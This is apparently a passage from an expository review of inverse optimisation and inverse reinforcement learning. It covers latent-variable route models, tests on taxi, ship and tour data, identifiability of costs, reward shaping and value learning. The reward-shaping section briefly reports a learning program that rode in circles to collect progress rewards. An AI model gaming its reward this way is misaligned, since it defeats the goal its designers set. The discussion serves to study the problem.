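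An ordinary variational autoencoder can take in a route vector and output a probability for each edge. But it predicts each edge separately, so the selected edges may not form a route. Suppose that, at some point z, the decoder gives 40% to s-a-t, 35% to s-b-t and 25% to s-a-b-t in the five-edge graph. The edge probabilities are then 65% for s→a, 60% for b→t, 40% for a→t, 35% for s→b and 25% for a→b. Keeping the edges above 50% leaves s→a and b→t, which don't connect.

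### Decoding into costs

The IO-LVM decoder outputs a cost for every edge, and a solver finds the cheapest route at those costs, so the result is always a valid route. The analyst can also keep the costs and change the start and destination, which would make no sense with a list of edge probabilities.

For each observed route, training goes through six steps:

1. The encoder reads the route, and optionally its start and destination, and outputs μ and σ.
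2. The program draws a latent point z from that distribution.
3. The decoder turns z into edge costs, and a final function makes them all positive.
4. The program adds random noise to the costs and calls the solver once.
5. It computes the loss.
6. It updates the weights of both networks to reduce the loss.

The loss is

average over z of [⟨c, x̂⟩ − E min⟨c + noise, x⟩] + β × divergence from the prior,

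where c is the decoder's output for z, and the minimum runs over the allowed routes. The part in square brackets is the Fenchel-Young loss from the section on game maps. The chain rule carries its gradient, the observed route minus the average route under noise, back through the decoder and the encoder. As before, one solver call per route is enough, even though z is now random too.

A small version with one latent number shows what training does. Suppose the decoder has learned these costs for the five-edge graph:

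| Edge | Cost |
|---|---|
| s→a | 3 − z/2 |
| a→t | 4 − z/2 |
| s→b | 2 + z/2 |
| b→t | 3 + z/2 |
| a→b | 2 |

At z = 0 these are the prior costs. Route s-a-t costs 7 − z, s-b-t costs 5 + z and s-a-b-t costs 8, so the solver returns s-b-t when z is below 1 and s-a-t when it is above. Suppose a traveller takes s-a-t, but the encoder places this route at z = 0. If the noise is small, the solver returns s-b-t, and the gradient is 1 for the two edges through a and −1 for the two edges through b. Raising z lowers the first pair of costs and raises the second, so the update increases this traveller's z. A traveller who takes s-b-t can stay at 0. The two travellers end up at different values of z, although nobody labelled them.

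The observed route shows only that z is above 1, and different values in that range can lead to different predictions for another trip. From s to b, the direct road costs 2 + z/2 and the detour through a costs 5 − z/2, so a traveller at z = 2 drives directly and one at z = 4 takes the detour. Both values fit the observed route s-a-t equally well. The divergence penalty favours the one closer to 0, so it has the same role as the prior costs in Burton and Toint's program.

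Lahoud and colleagues assume that every observed route is optimal under its own costs. On its own, this assumption rules out almost nothing, because any path that visits no node twice is the cheapest under some positive costs, such as very low costs on its edges and high ones everywhere else. Even a lost driver's route can therefore be optimal under some costs. The small number of latent dimensions and the divergence penalty limit the model by making unusual routes hard to represent.

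### Three travellers on an artificial map

The first experiment used a random graph with 700 nodes and 7,230 edges, in which nearby nodes were more likely to be connected. Lahoud and colleagues simulated three agents that all preferred short edges. One had higher costs in the south, another in the north, and the third had no such bias. They also added random noise to each agent's costs before every trip, so the same agent did not always take the same path. They used 5,000 of the 6,000 paths for training.

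With two latent dimensions and many different pairs of start and destination, IO-LVM placed each agent's paths in a separate region of the latent space without receiving the agents' identities. An ordinary variational autoencoder grouped the paths by where they ran on the map, so each agent's paths were scattered across several regions. This is good evidence that decoding through a solver leads the model to organise routes by cost. But the test suits the model well, because the three agents differ only in how they value north against south. The comparison is also visual, with no score for how cleanly the groups separate.

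Lahoud and colleagues then varied β on a second set of 6,000 paths, which all had the same start and destination. As β rose, the model reproduced fewer distinct paths and matched the observed edges less well. They regard a moderate value as a way of removing noise. When they encoded and decoded recorded taxi routes, the model returned similar routes without some of the odd turns. An odd turn isn't noise if the driver had a reason for it, such as a passenger asking for a stop.

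### Tours of 14 and 29 cities

For tours, Lahoud and colleagues took two maps from TSPLIB, a standard library of travelling-salesman problems. The burma14 map has 14 places in Myanmar and 91 roads, and bayg29 has 29 places in Bavaria and 406 roads. They generated the road costs from the distances and a nonlinear function of either 3 or 50 hidden features, then computed a tour from the costs. For each map and number of features, they used 2,400 tours for training and 600 for testing.

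The table shows how often each model returned exactly the tour given to its encoder. The number after each model's name is its number of latent dimensions. The first results column comes from solving the problem with straight-line distances as costs.

| Map and hidden features | Distances | Autoencoder, 2 | Autoencoder, 10 | IO-LVM, 2 | IO-LVM, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| burma14, 3 | 9.0% | 55.2% | 78.4% | 82.7% | 91.0% |
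| bayg29, 3 | 4.5% | 15.4% | 46.0% | 37.3% | 77.1% |
| burma14, 50 | 1.3% | 9.8% | 45.3% | 29.6% | 78.3% |
| bayg29, 50 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 1.5% | 31.9% |

IO-LVM also needs less data than the autoencoder. On the hardest version, with ten latent dimensions, it matched 20.8% of the tours after training on 1,000 and 58.3% after training on 10,000. The autoencoder matched 0.8% and 11.8%, and with 100 latent dimensions it matched only 30.2% after training on 10,000.

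These figures measure how well the model reconstructs tours, not how well it predicts them. The encoder receives the same tour that the model must produce, so a match means that ten numbers store enough information for the decoder and solver to reconstruct it. That is still an achievement, since burma14 has about 3 billion possible tours and bayg29 about 1.5 × 10²⁹, and the 600 test tours were new to the model. But the test would be of little use to a delivery company, which needs to know the tour before the driver sets out.

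Part of the advantage over the autoencoder comes from the solver's guarantee of a valid tour. On burma14 with three hidden features and ten latent dimensions, the autoencoder recovered 97.6% of the correct roads and IO-LVM 98.5%. The gap in exact matches is much wider because a tour with one wrong road counts as a failure, and many of the autoencoder's outputs were not valid tours. It would have been useful to also compare IO-LVM with a repaired autoencoder, where a solver finds the tour with the highest total probability under the autoencoder's output. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to learning costs and how much to having a solver at the end.

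The test also doesn't show whether the learned costs are right. Lahoud and colleagues generated the true costs and could have compared them with the decoder's output, but they scored only the routes. As in the four-city example, adding the same amount to every road at one city doesn't change which tour is best, so with 14 cities the costs can change in 14 independent ways without affecting the result. An analyst would have to remove these differences and fix the scale before comparing the costs. Even then, one tour provides only inequalities between 91 unknown costs, and a model can satisfy them with costs far from the true ones.

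### Predicting the spread of routes

A third set of tests was closer to a test of prediction. Lahoud and colleagues fixed a start and destination, drew many points from the learned latent space, and used the solver to find a route for each. They then compared how often the generated and the real routes used each edge.

They did this for one pair of nodes on the artificial graph and for the most frequent pairs in two real data sets. The ship data came from the Danish Maritime Authority and covered the first weeks of January, May and June 2024. The team placed the ships' positions on a grid of 2,513 nodes, which gave about 2,500 voyages, and trained on 2,000 of them. The taxi data consisted of 101,344 trips in San Francisco on a graph of 1,125 nodes. The team trained on 70% of the drivers and tested on the others. Training on the taxi trips took about two days on a desktop processor, mostly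 because of the solver calls.

The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predicted and real edge use, which is 0 when the two are identical. The first row uses straight-line distances with random noise, and the second uses the noisy-solver method of Berthet and colleagues, which learns one list of costs for everyone.

| Method | Artificial graph | Ships | Taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances plus noise | 0.777 | 0.795 | 0.707 |
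| One list of costs plus noise | 0.058 | 0.164 | 0.439 |
| Autoencoder | 0.060 | no result | 0.599 |
| IO-LVM | 0.054 | 0.141 | 0.289 |

(The autoencoder's training did not converge on the ship data, which has few voyages for so large a graph.)

IO-LVM has the lowest divergence each time. On the artificial graph, however, its lead over a single list of costs is smaller than the variation between runs, even though three different agents produced the data. This is possibly because the divergence is computed over edges rather than whole routes. In the previous section's example, one driver always went north and the other always went south, so each road carried half of their combined trips. A model with no preference for either route would get a perfect score on these two drivers, so the measure can miss the differences that a latent space is meant to capture.

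The lead is largest for taxis, but the comparison there is weaker. Lahoud and colleagues trained the single-cost model separately for the other two data sets, but for taxis they used the costs decoded from the average of IO-LVM's latent points, arguing that a single-cost model is equivalent to IO-LVM with one point. The two have the same form, but a separately trained model might arrive at different costs. If half the drivers favour the motorway and half avoid it, the average may decode into costs that suit neither half, and training a single point directly could fit the combined traffic better. The reported gap of 0.15 may therefore overstate the benefit of the latent space.

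They also tried to detect unusual taxi routes from the airport to Union Square. They created two outliers, the shortest route by distance and a route forced around a blocked area, and compared each with the routes that IO-LVM generated. Both outliers scored higher than most real trips, but a few real trips also scored high. With only two outliers, both artificial, the test illustrates a possible use more than it measures accuracy.

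### One trip as a guide to the next

If a latent point describes a driver's preferences, finding the point for one of the driver's trips should help us predict the others. The taxi records identify drivers, so they would allow this test, but the reported experiments use the identities only to separate training drivers from test drivers.

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, ran a test of this kind with another latent-variable method. They used data on 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic between 2016 and 2024, on a grid of hexagons about 7 kilometres wide. They compared three models, each given 20 features describing the ice, weather, position and ship. The first calculated costs as a weighted sum of the features, and the second used a neural network. The third used the same network and added eight latent numbers for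 each ship, inferred from three of the ship's voyages. They tested the models on other voyages by 41 ships that did not appear in the training data.

| Model | Average log probability of the ship's next move |
|---|---|
| Random valid move | −1.90 |
| Weighted sum | −1.76 |
| Neural network | −1.49 |
| Neural network with latent numbers | −1.62 |

The latent numbers made the predictions worse. If Vaidheeswaran and colleagues had left out the middle model, as they say researchers usually do, the latent numbers would have appeared to help, because the third model still predicts better than the first.

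The ships behaved differently, but mostly because they sailed different routes. Grouping the voyages by origin and destination accounted for more of the variation than grouping them by ship. The latent numbers also duplicated information already in the model's input. A linear formula based on them could recover much of the variation in the nine recorded ship features (R² = 0.63). The team removed those nine features from the input so that the latent numbers could add information, but the model without latent numbers still did better.

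This result doesn't directly refute IO-LVM, which receives no features and so has to encode the season, the weather and the ship's size in its latent space. The Arctic study also modelled only direction, and ships on the same route differed mainly in speed. But the Arctic study does suggest a comparison that the Danish tests lack, with a model that has one cost function and takes the ship's recorded dimensions as input. If that model predicted the voyages as well as IO-LVM, hidden preferences wouldn't be needed to explain them.

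The Arctic study also found that success at predicting the next move did not carry over to producing complete routes. The weighted sum was worst at predicting the next move, but its complete routes were closest to the real ones, although they did not stop at the destination. The two neural-network models produced routes 12 to 14 times too long.

### Are equally cheap tours equally likely?

Lahoud and colleagues use a proposition to justify how they add noise. If all allowed routes have the same number of edges, as tours do, then independent noise with the same variance on every edge leaves each route's average cost unchanged and gives every route's cost the same variance. They conclude that the noise favours no route, and that routes with the same cost influence the gradient with the same probability.

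The calculation is correct. The noise in a route's cost is the sum of the noise on its edges, so its variance is σ² times the number of edges. But the conclusion about probability does not follow, because a route's chance of being cheapest also depends on how much noise it shares with the other routes.

The six-city example from the section on single tours shows this. After the smallest correction, the observed tour abcdef and three rivals all cost 17.5, and the fifth tour costs 19. The observed tour shares four of its six roads with each rival, while any two rivals share only three. If we add normal noise that is small compared with the gap of 1.5, an exact formula shows that the solver returns abcdef 18.5% of the time and each rival 27.2% of the time. All four tours have the same average cost and variance, but the one that overlaps most with the others is least often the cheapest.

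The conclusion holds in one case, when a road joins every pair of cities and all roads cost the same. Renaming the cities can then turn any tour into any other, so all tours must be equally likely. This symmetry disappears once the costs differ.

The training method is still valid, because the gradient formula holds whatever the overlap, but the overlap affects how we should interpret the costs. Suppose a driver is indifferent between the four tied tours and takes each equally often. Fitting one list of costs with this noise would give abcdef a slightly lower cost than the other three, to compensate for how rarely the noise selects it. An analyst might mistake that difference for a preference.

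Transport researchers would probably not want equal probabilities anyway. According to *Choice probabilities and correlations in closed-form route choice models* (2021), they agree that route choice models must account for overlap. *A Microscopic Decision Model for Route Choice and Event-Driven Revisions* (2018) uses a three-route example like the one in the section on taxi drivers, but varies the overlap between two of the routes. At 5% overlap, each route should have a probability of about a third, and at 95%, the separate route should have about a half. Independent noise that grows with the length of the road gives the separate route 33.8% and 46.4%, close to both figures.

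### Wide ships and the Øresund

Lahoud and colleagues divided the ships' two-dimensional latent space into hexagons and calculated the average width of the ships in each. Wide ships were rare in one corner, although the model had no data on width. A third latent dimension added nothing because it was almost a copy of the second.

They then drew points from three parts of the space and used the decoded costs to plan a voyage north from the waters east of Denmark, between two nodes that no training voyage had connected. The ship could take the Øresund, the shorter route, between Denmark and Sweden, or the Great Belt, further west between the Danish islands. For some regions of the space with wide ships, the planned route went through the Great Belt.

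These high costs for wide ships in the Øresund may reflect the shallow water rather than their captains' preferences. The southern part of the strait has two channels, Drogden on the Danish side and Flintrännan on the Swedish side. The Swedish Maritime Administration's *Mariners reference card for SOUNDREP* gives a depth of 8.0 metres for both at mean sea level. Piloted ships in Flintrännan may have a draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline) of at most 7.2 metres.

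The Great Belt is deeper than the Øresund, according to guidance for the Danish straits from OCIMF, an oil-shipping industry body. Route T, the main deep-water passage between the Baltic and the North Sea, runs through the Great Belt. Further north on the same route, the Danish Maritime Authority's *DW-routes between Læsø og Anholt and east of Grenå* recommends special lanes, at least 19 metres deep, for ships with a draught of 10 metres or more. Ships with that draught can't sail through the Øresund.

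The latent space probably reflects draught at least partly, because wide ships also tend to have deep draughts. The channels are 300 and 370 metres wide, so width alone would not keep these ships out. Preference or company policy may also contribute, since some wide ships sail with little cargo and could use either strait. Lahoud and colleagues report average widths, not draughts, but ships' tracking signals usually include the draught reported by the crew, so this could be checked. If depth is the reason, ships with a draught below about 7 metres should use both straits, and those with a draught above 8 metres should never appear in the Øresund, however much time it would save.

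The model could represent this limit only as a cost, because it used the same grid for every ship and that grid included the Øresund. To keep deep-draft ships out, it had to give the strait a high cost. This works for the recorded voyages, but if Denmark charged a high enough toll in the Great Belt, the model would send those ships through the Øresund, where they would run aground.

### Telling a limit from a cost

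The same thing can happen on the five-edge graph. A lorry takes s-a-t because the bridge on b→t is too weak to carry it. An analyst who doesn't know about the bridge can explain the choice by raising the cost of b→t from 3 to 5.5, so that s-b-t costs 7.5 and s-a-t still costs 7. Then roadworks add 1 to the cost of a→t. Since s-a-t now costs 8, the analyst predicts that the lorry will switch to s-b-t, but it stays on s-a-t because it still can't cross the bridge. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to show that a penalty and a constraint can fit the same behaviour but lead to different predictions in a new setting.

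Their survey covers methods that take the costs as known and instead infer which states or actions are forbidden. One of them, by Scobee and Sastry, uses the maximum-entropy model to find, among the edges the traveller never used, the one whose removal eliminates the most probability. Here that probability is computed at the prior costs.

| Forbidden edge | Routes removed | Probability removed |
|---|---|---|
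| b→t | s-b-t and s-a-b-t | 0.886 |
| s→b | s-b-t | 0.844 |
| a→b | s-a-b-t | 0.042 |

It picks b→t, the weak bridge, which leaves s-a-t as the only route. On a larger graph, it would keep forbidding edges until the next one explained too little to be worth adding. Without this stopping rule, it could forbid every edge the traveller never used, which would fit the data perfectly but predict nothing new.

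This answer depends on the prior costs being right. A driver who could cross the bridge but hates heights would produce the same data, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the bridge was closed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour, and that researchers assume known rewards to narrow the choice. To separate the two explanations, an analyst needs trips on which the alternative route was much worse than usual, because a driver who merely dislikes the bridge will cross it when the alternative is bad enough.

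Where the limit is known, the simplest remedy is to give it to the solver. IO-LVM already passes the start and destination to the solver as requirements of each trip, and it could pass a ship's draught in the same way. The solver would then exclude channels that are too shallow, and the costs would only have to account for choices the ship had. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues likewise recommend including known operating rules as explicit constraints for Arctic navigation.

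A very large cost can stand in for a single closed road, since both lead to the same routes, but this approach can fail when the limit applies to the whole trip. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that when travellers have different goals, there may be no single penalty that can replace a constraint for all of them, even if the analyst knows those goals.

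An electric van might pass two steep shortcuts but have enough battery for only one. On Monday, the first would save ten minutes and the second eight, so the driver takes the first. If a hidden cost explains why the driver skipped the second shortcut, that cost must be at least eight minutes. On Tuesday, traffic has changed, and the first would save one minute and the second two. The driver takes the second, so its hidden cost can be at most two minutes. No fixed cost for the second shortcut fits both days, even though the driver took the fastest route the battery allowed each time.

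## Comparing the cases: what observed routes reveal about costs

In the electric van example, no fixed list of costs could explain two days of driving. More commonly, very different lists of costs explain the same routes equally well. An analyst would notice this by comparing the learned costs with the true ones, but few studies in the seven cases did so.

| Case | What was observed | Costs assumed | Treatment of misfit | Success measured on |
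|---|---|---|---|---|
| City roads | Chosen paths | One list | None allowed | Neither (computing effort) |
| One observed tour | A single tour | One list | None allowed | Neither (computing effort) |
| Taxis and Google Maps | GPS trips | One list | Penalty for improbable routes | Routes |
| Amazon deliveries | Thousands of tours | One list per depot | Penalty for missing a margin | Routes, and costs in a simulation |
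| Game maps and flags | Pictures with their best routes | One function from pictures to costs | Penalty for differing from the best route | Routes, and the capitals' locations |
| Mice in a maze | Movements | Several reward maps | Penalty for improbable moves | Moves, and rewards in simulations |
| Latent space (IO-LVM) | Unlabelled paths and tours | One list for each latent point | Penalty for extra cost under noise | Routes |

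All the tests against true costs used simulated travellers, except the one with the flags, whose true locations were known. The only other check on real travellers compared the mice's learned rewards with dopamine.

### One update, several predictions

The methods that learn by gradient steps share one update:

c ← c − η(x̂ − predicted route),

where η is the step size. The prediction can be a single route or an average of many. The table shows what three methods predict for the five-edge graph at the prior costs, in the usual edge order (s→a, a→t, s→b, b→t, a→b).

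| Method | How it predicts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | Average over all routes, weighted by exp(−cost) | (0.156, 0.114, 0.844, 0.886, 0.042) |
| Margin (Amazon) | Cheapest route after raising the cost of the observed edges and lowering the rest | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Noisy solver | Average of the cheapest routes under random noise | (0.175, 0.152, 0.825, 0.848, 0.023) |

Lahoud and colleagues also use the noisy solver. Models with hidden types weight each route's update by the probability that the route belongs to the type. The interpolation method used on the game maps replaces x̂ with the route that the solver returns after a push towards x̂, which is x̂ itself if the push is strong enough. The software library *PyEPO* (2022) includes the noisy-solver update, and *Decision-Focused Learning for Multistage Stochastic Programs* (2026) applies it to scheduling repairs in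 power networks.

Even Burton and Toint's least-squares program fits the pattern. For the traveller who takes s-a-t, its solution is the prior costs minus 0.5 × (x̂ − cheapest route).

Because of this shared form, the update can't change the difference at any node between incoming and outgoing costs, meaning the total cost of the edges entering the node minus the total cost of the edges leaving it. A route that passes through a node uses one edge of each kind, so it changes both totals equally. At the start and the destination, the observed and predicted routes have opposite effects on the difference, which cancel. At node a, the difference is 3 − (4 + 2) = −3 at the prior costs, and it is still −3 after the least-squares correction, the maximum-entropy step and all three margin steps in the earlier sections.

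This part of the answer comes from the starting costs, however many routes the analyst observes. A ban on negative costs, a penalty term or a neural network can change it, but those changes come from the analyst's modelling choices, not from the routes. Berthet and colleagues note that their model determines costs only up to directions that don't affect the choice between routes, and that this is harmless for prediction. The second point is true as long as the set of possible routes stays the same.

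### What paths cannot reveal

For paths, the undetermined part consists of potential shifts. Give each node i any number φ(i), and change the costs to

c′(i→j) = c(i→j) + φ(i) − φ(j).

On s-a-t, the changes add up to φ(s) − φ(a) + φ(a) − φ(t) = φ(s) − φ(t). The intermediate terms cancel on every other path too, so the cost of every path from s to t changes by φ(s) − φ(t). The lowest-cost path therefore stays the same, and so do the probabilities in the maximum-entropy model, which depend only on differences between route costs.

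The two explanations of s-a-t in the first section, (2, 3, 2, 3, 2) and (3, 4, 3, 4, 2), differ by a potential shift, with φ equal to 2, 1, 1 and 0 at s, a, b and t. Travellers with either set of costs choose the same path between any two points in this graph. Their choices differed only when the city built a direct road from s to t with a known cost.

The five-edge graph has four nodes, and adding the same number to every φ changes nothing, so there are three independent shifts. That leaves two quantities that paths can reveal: the cost of a→t relative to going from a to t through b, and the cost of s→b relative to going from s to b through a. In a connected graph with n nodes and m directed edges, paths can reveal at most m − n + 1 independent combinations of the m costs. For Burton and Toint's first city, with 246 nodes and 351 edges, this limit is 106. The other 245 depend on the planners'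 figures.

These shifts also appear in Xu and Zhang's description of the explaining set, which builds the set partly from cuts. Three of the four cuts that apply to s-a-t correspond to potential shifts. The fourth consists of s→a and b→t. Raising the cost of both edges is not a shift, because s-a-b-t uses both and the other two routes each use only one.

An analyst can rule out shifts by assuming that both directions of a two-way street have the same cost, because a shift raises the cost of one direction and lowers the cost of the other by the same amount. This assumption would be wrong for a cyclist on a hill, since riding up is harder than riding down.

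### What tours cannot reveal

For tours, the undetermined part is a constant for each city. If we add h(A) to the cost of every road at city A, the cost of every tour rises by the same amount, 2h(A), because every tour uses exactly two of those roads, one to arrive and one to leave. The same is true of every other city, whatever constants we choose.

If a road joins every pair of n cities, there are n(n − 1)/2 road costs and n independent constants. Tours can therefore reveal at most n(n − 3)/2 combinations of the costs. On the two maps in the IO-LVM experiments, the limit is 77 out of 91 for burma14 and 377 out of 406 for bayg29.

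The constants remain undetermined even when the observed tours visit different sets of cities. Amazon's drivers visit different zones each day, but all the tours being compared on a given day visit the same zones, so the constants cancel. In the additive version of the Amazon method, each update leaves the total cost of the edges into a zone unchanged unless a cost reaches zero. So if the costs of all the edges into a zone start too high, they will tend to stay too high.

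This matters when the driver can choose whether to visit a stop, but not to a company that only wants to predict the order of stops. At the prior costs of the four-city example, the cheapest tour is ABDC, which costs 17, and a trip through only A, B and C costs 12. Suppose skipping D costs the driver 7, perhaps because the customer complains. Now add 2 to the cost of each of the three roads at D.

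| | Prior costs | With 2 added to each road at D |
|---|---|---|
| Tour ABCD | 19 | 23 |
| Tour ABDC | 17 | 21 |
| Tour ACBD | 22 | 26 |
| Trip ABC, plus 7 for skipping D | 19 | 19 |
| Cheapest choice | Visit D | Skip D |

Both lists of costs rank the three full tours in the same order, so no number of observed full tours can distinguish them. The lists also predict the same route if a dispatcher removes D, and their predictions differ only when the driver decides whether to visit D.

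### Potential shifts as reward shaping

Researchers in reinforcement learning knew about potential shifts before they used them to study inverse problems. A program that learns by trial and error may take a long time to find a distant goal, so programmers often add rewards for progress along the way, which is called reward shaping. This can go wrong. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which a program learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the starting point.

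*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which rewards can be added without changing the best policy. For a step from state i to state j, the programmer can add γΦ(j) − Φ(i), where Φ is any function of the states and the discount factor γ sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. Moving away from the goal then loses as much reward as moving towards it gained, so circling gains nothing.

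On a road network without discounting, γ is 1 and the reward is minus the cost, so adding Φ(j) − Φ(i) to the reward adds Φ(i) − Φ(j) to the cost, which is a potential shift. With discounting, the potential at the destination must be zero, because routes can reach it after different numbers of steps and its discounted value would otherwise differ between them.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some decision process. But on a single known graph, many other changes leave the cheapest route the same. For example, raising the cost of a→b from 2 to 10 is not a potential shift, but s-a-t remains the cheapest route.

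A comparison with physics suggests a fair way to check learned costs. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) describes potential shaping as the gradient of a function on a graph, like a force field derived from a potential energy. From each set of rewards that differ only by shaping, Jenner and colleagues pick the one with zero divergence. Without discounting, zero divergence means that the costs on the edges entering each node have the same sum as the costs on the edges leaving it. The prior costs of the five-edge graph then become (1, 0, −1, 0, 1). The route totals become 1, −1 and 2, which differ by the same amounts as the original 7, 5 and 8.

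An analyst can convert both the learned and true costs to this form and compare them without counting potential shifts as errors. The negative cost is harmless here because the graph has no loops. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also uses a fixed rule to select one reward from such a set. These rules make answers comparable, but they don't identify which member of the set is the traveller's.

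### When behaviour identifies a reward

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given policy when the traveller's choices follow the maximum-entropy model. On a road network without discounting, their formula becomes

c(i→j) = −log p(i→j) + W(i) − W(j),

where p(i→j) is the probability of taking that road from i, and W(i) is the expected cost of the rest of the trip, adjusted for the randomness of the choices. The observed choices determine p, but they allow any W.

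If we set W to zero everywhere, the cost of each road is minus the logarithm of its probability. For the choice probabilities at the prior costs, this gives (1.86, 0.31, 0.17, 0, 1.31), which predicts the same route frequencies as (3, 4, 2, 3, 2). With W equal everywhere, the traveller has no reason to look beyond the next road, so the same choices fit both a traveller who plans the whole trip and one who considers only the next road.

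*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to 2002 econometrics work by Magnac and Thesmar. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, where rewards for actions the expert never takes are also undetermined.

Cao and colleagues also show how observing a second traveller can help identify the rewards. Suppose two travellers have the same rewards but discount the future differently. A change in the rewards leaves both travellers' choices the same only if it is a potential shift for both discount factors. If the available actions have sufficiently varied effects, the only such change is adding the same constant to every reward. This is also true if the travellers share a discount factor but face sufficiently different transitions. These results assume a process that never ends, where an equal bonus at every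 step doesn't affect the choices.

The analyst also has to know the discount factors. In a toy problem with two experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found a reward that fitted both experts for every pair of discount factors tried, but about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

A single traveller can be enough if the destination is not fixed. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies travellers who make a fixed number of moves and can end anywhere. A potential shift changes each trip's total by an amount that depends on where the trip ends, so the choice of endpoint can reveal the shift. When every state is reachable from every other, each move has only one possible result, and choices follow the maximum-entropy model, sufficiently long trips determine every reward up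 to a constant if and only if the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop.

A branching maze shows why this condition is necessary. Suppose a mouse must move at every step, so it alternates between even and odd distances from the entrance. If we add 1 to the reward at every even distance and subtract 1 at every odd distance, the changes cancel on every trip of ten moves. If the mouse can also stand still, it can collect the extra reward by waiting at an even distance, and its behaviour reveals the change. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists to let the mouse stand still.

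*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares what different kinds of data leave undetermined, and finds that noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones. If a traveller always takes the best route, we can't detect a rise in the cost of a→b from 2 to 10. If the traveller's choices follow the maximum-entropy model, the rise makes s-a-b-t rarer, and we can detect it from enough trips, provided we know the exact form of the noise.

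Skalse and colleagues also find that most kinds of data are enough to compute the best policy in the same environment, but may not be enough if the environment changes. Suppose a ferry from a lands at b on nine days out of ten, and at t on the other day because of bad weather. Passengers have to decide before they know where it will land, so their choices reveal only the average cost of the crossing. That average is 2 if the crossing always costs 2, but it is also 2 if the crossing costs 1 when the ferry lands at b and 11 when it lands at t. If bad weather becomes as common as good weather, the average stays at 2 in the first case and rises to 6 in the second.

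Learned rewards can transfer to new environments even if the analyst never fully identifies them, provided the data are varied enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that the rewards transfer when the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent.

### Choosing more informative observations

Trips with different endpoints narrow the explaining set, as the trip from s to b did in the first section, but they don't rule out potential shifts. A shift changes the costs of the direct road to b and the detour through a by the same amount, φ(s) − φ(b), so it doesn't affect which one the traveller chooses. Closing a road also narrows the set without ruling out shifts. If a→t is closed, the traveller has to choose between s-b-t and s-a-b-t, which shows only how those two routes rank.

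We can use tolls to measure how strong a preference is. Suppose we know that s-a-t is between €0 and €8 cheaper for the traveller than s-b-t. We charge €4 on s→a. If the traveller still takes s-a-t, the difference is at least €4, so we try €6 next. If the traveller switches, we try €2. Each trip halves the range, and after ten trips it is less than one cent wide. Because the tolls are in euros, they also fix the scale of the inferred costs. If the traveller sometimes chooses at random, we would need to observe several trips at each toll.

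*When to Identify Is to Control* (Klimm and Matuschke, 2026) determines which roads need tolls to make any chosen traffic flow optimal, if tolls can be negative (subsidies). The roads without tolls must not form a loop, even if we ignore their directions. In the five-edge graph, tolls on s→a and a→b are enough, and cameras on those two roads would be enough to tell which route a car took. A connected network needs at least m − n + 1 toll roads, which is also the number of cost combinations that paths can reveal. Fewer tolls may be enough for single routes than for divisible flows, but the smallest set is much harder to find.

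Cao and colleagues describe a related approach from Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in which the analyst chooses the environments in which to observe the expert. With suitable environments, the analyst can identify a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and an added constant.

We can also ask people to compare parts of routes. Skalse and colleagues show that comparing complete trips from the same start misses some potential shifts, but comparing arbitrary fragments detects them all if the noise in the answers follows a known pattern and we can repeat each question often enough. For example, we could ask whether a driver prefers s→a, a→t, or not driving at all. These fragments have different endpoints, so a potential shift changes the answers.

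We can get similar information without asking questions by offering the traveller an alternative with a known cost. Suppose a taxi from s to t saves the traveller the whole drive and has no other advantage or drawback. If the traveller accepts it at €10 but refuses it at €12, the drive costs them between €10 and €12. This bounds φ(s) − φ(t), which choices between roads cannot reveal. In the five-edge graph, varying two tolls would determine the two combinations of costs that path choices can reveal, and varying the taxi fares from s to each of the other three nodes would remove the ambiguity from the three potential shifts. Together, these measurements would determine all five costs.

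## From route costs to human values: when behaviour is not optimal

To infer costs from routes, an analyst has to assume how costs affect people's choices. Burton and Toint assumed that drivers take the lowest-cost route, and Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers take a route less often the higher its cost. If the assumption is wrong, the inferred costs can fit every observed route and still misrepresent what the traveller wants. This is a central problem for value learning, inferring what a person wants from behaviour or other evidence in a form a machine can act on.

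### Four explanations of one choice

In the five-edge example, the traveller takes s-a-t although s-b-t costs 2 less at the prior costs. The traveller's own costs may differ from the prior ones, but there are other possible explanations.

| Explanation | Traveller's costs | How the traveller chooses | Best route for the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the road through b | (3, 4, 4, 5, 2) | Takes the cheapest route | s-a-t |
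| Mistaken belief | (3, 4, 2, 3, 2) | Takes the route that seems cheapest, but thinks b→t costs 6 because of roadworks that have ended | s-b-t |
| Habit | (3, 4, 2, 3, 2) | Repeats the first route that worked | s-b-t |
| Opposite costs | (−3, −4, −4, −5, −2) | Takes the most expensive route | s-a-b-t |

The traveller with opposite costs enjoys being on the road and would be happiest on s-a-b-t, but always picks the least enjoyable route. Although this explanation is absurd, it predicts the same choices as a dislike of the road through b, on this graph and every other.

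If we want a program to plan trips for the traveller, we need to know which of the four explanations is right, because they lead to three different recommendations. We may not need to know this to predict tomorrow's trip.

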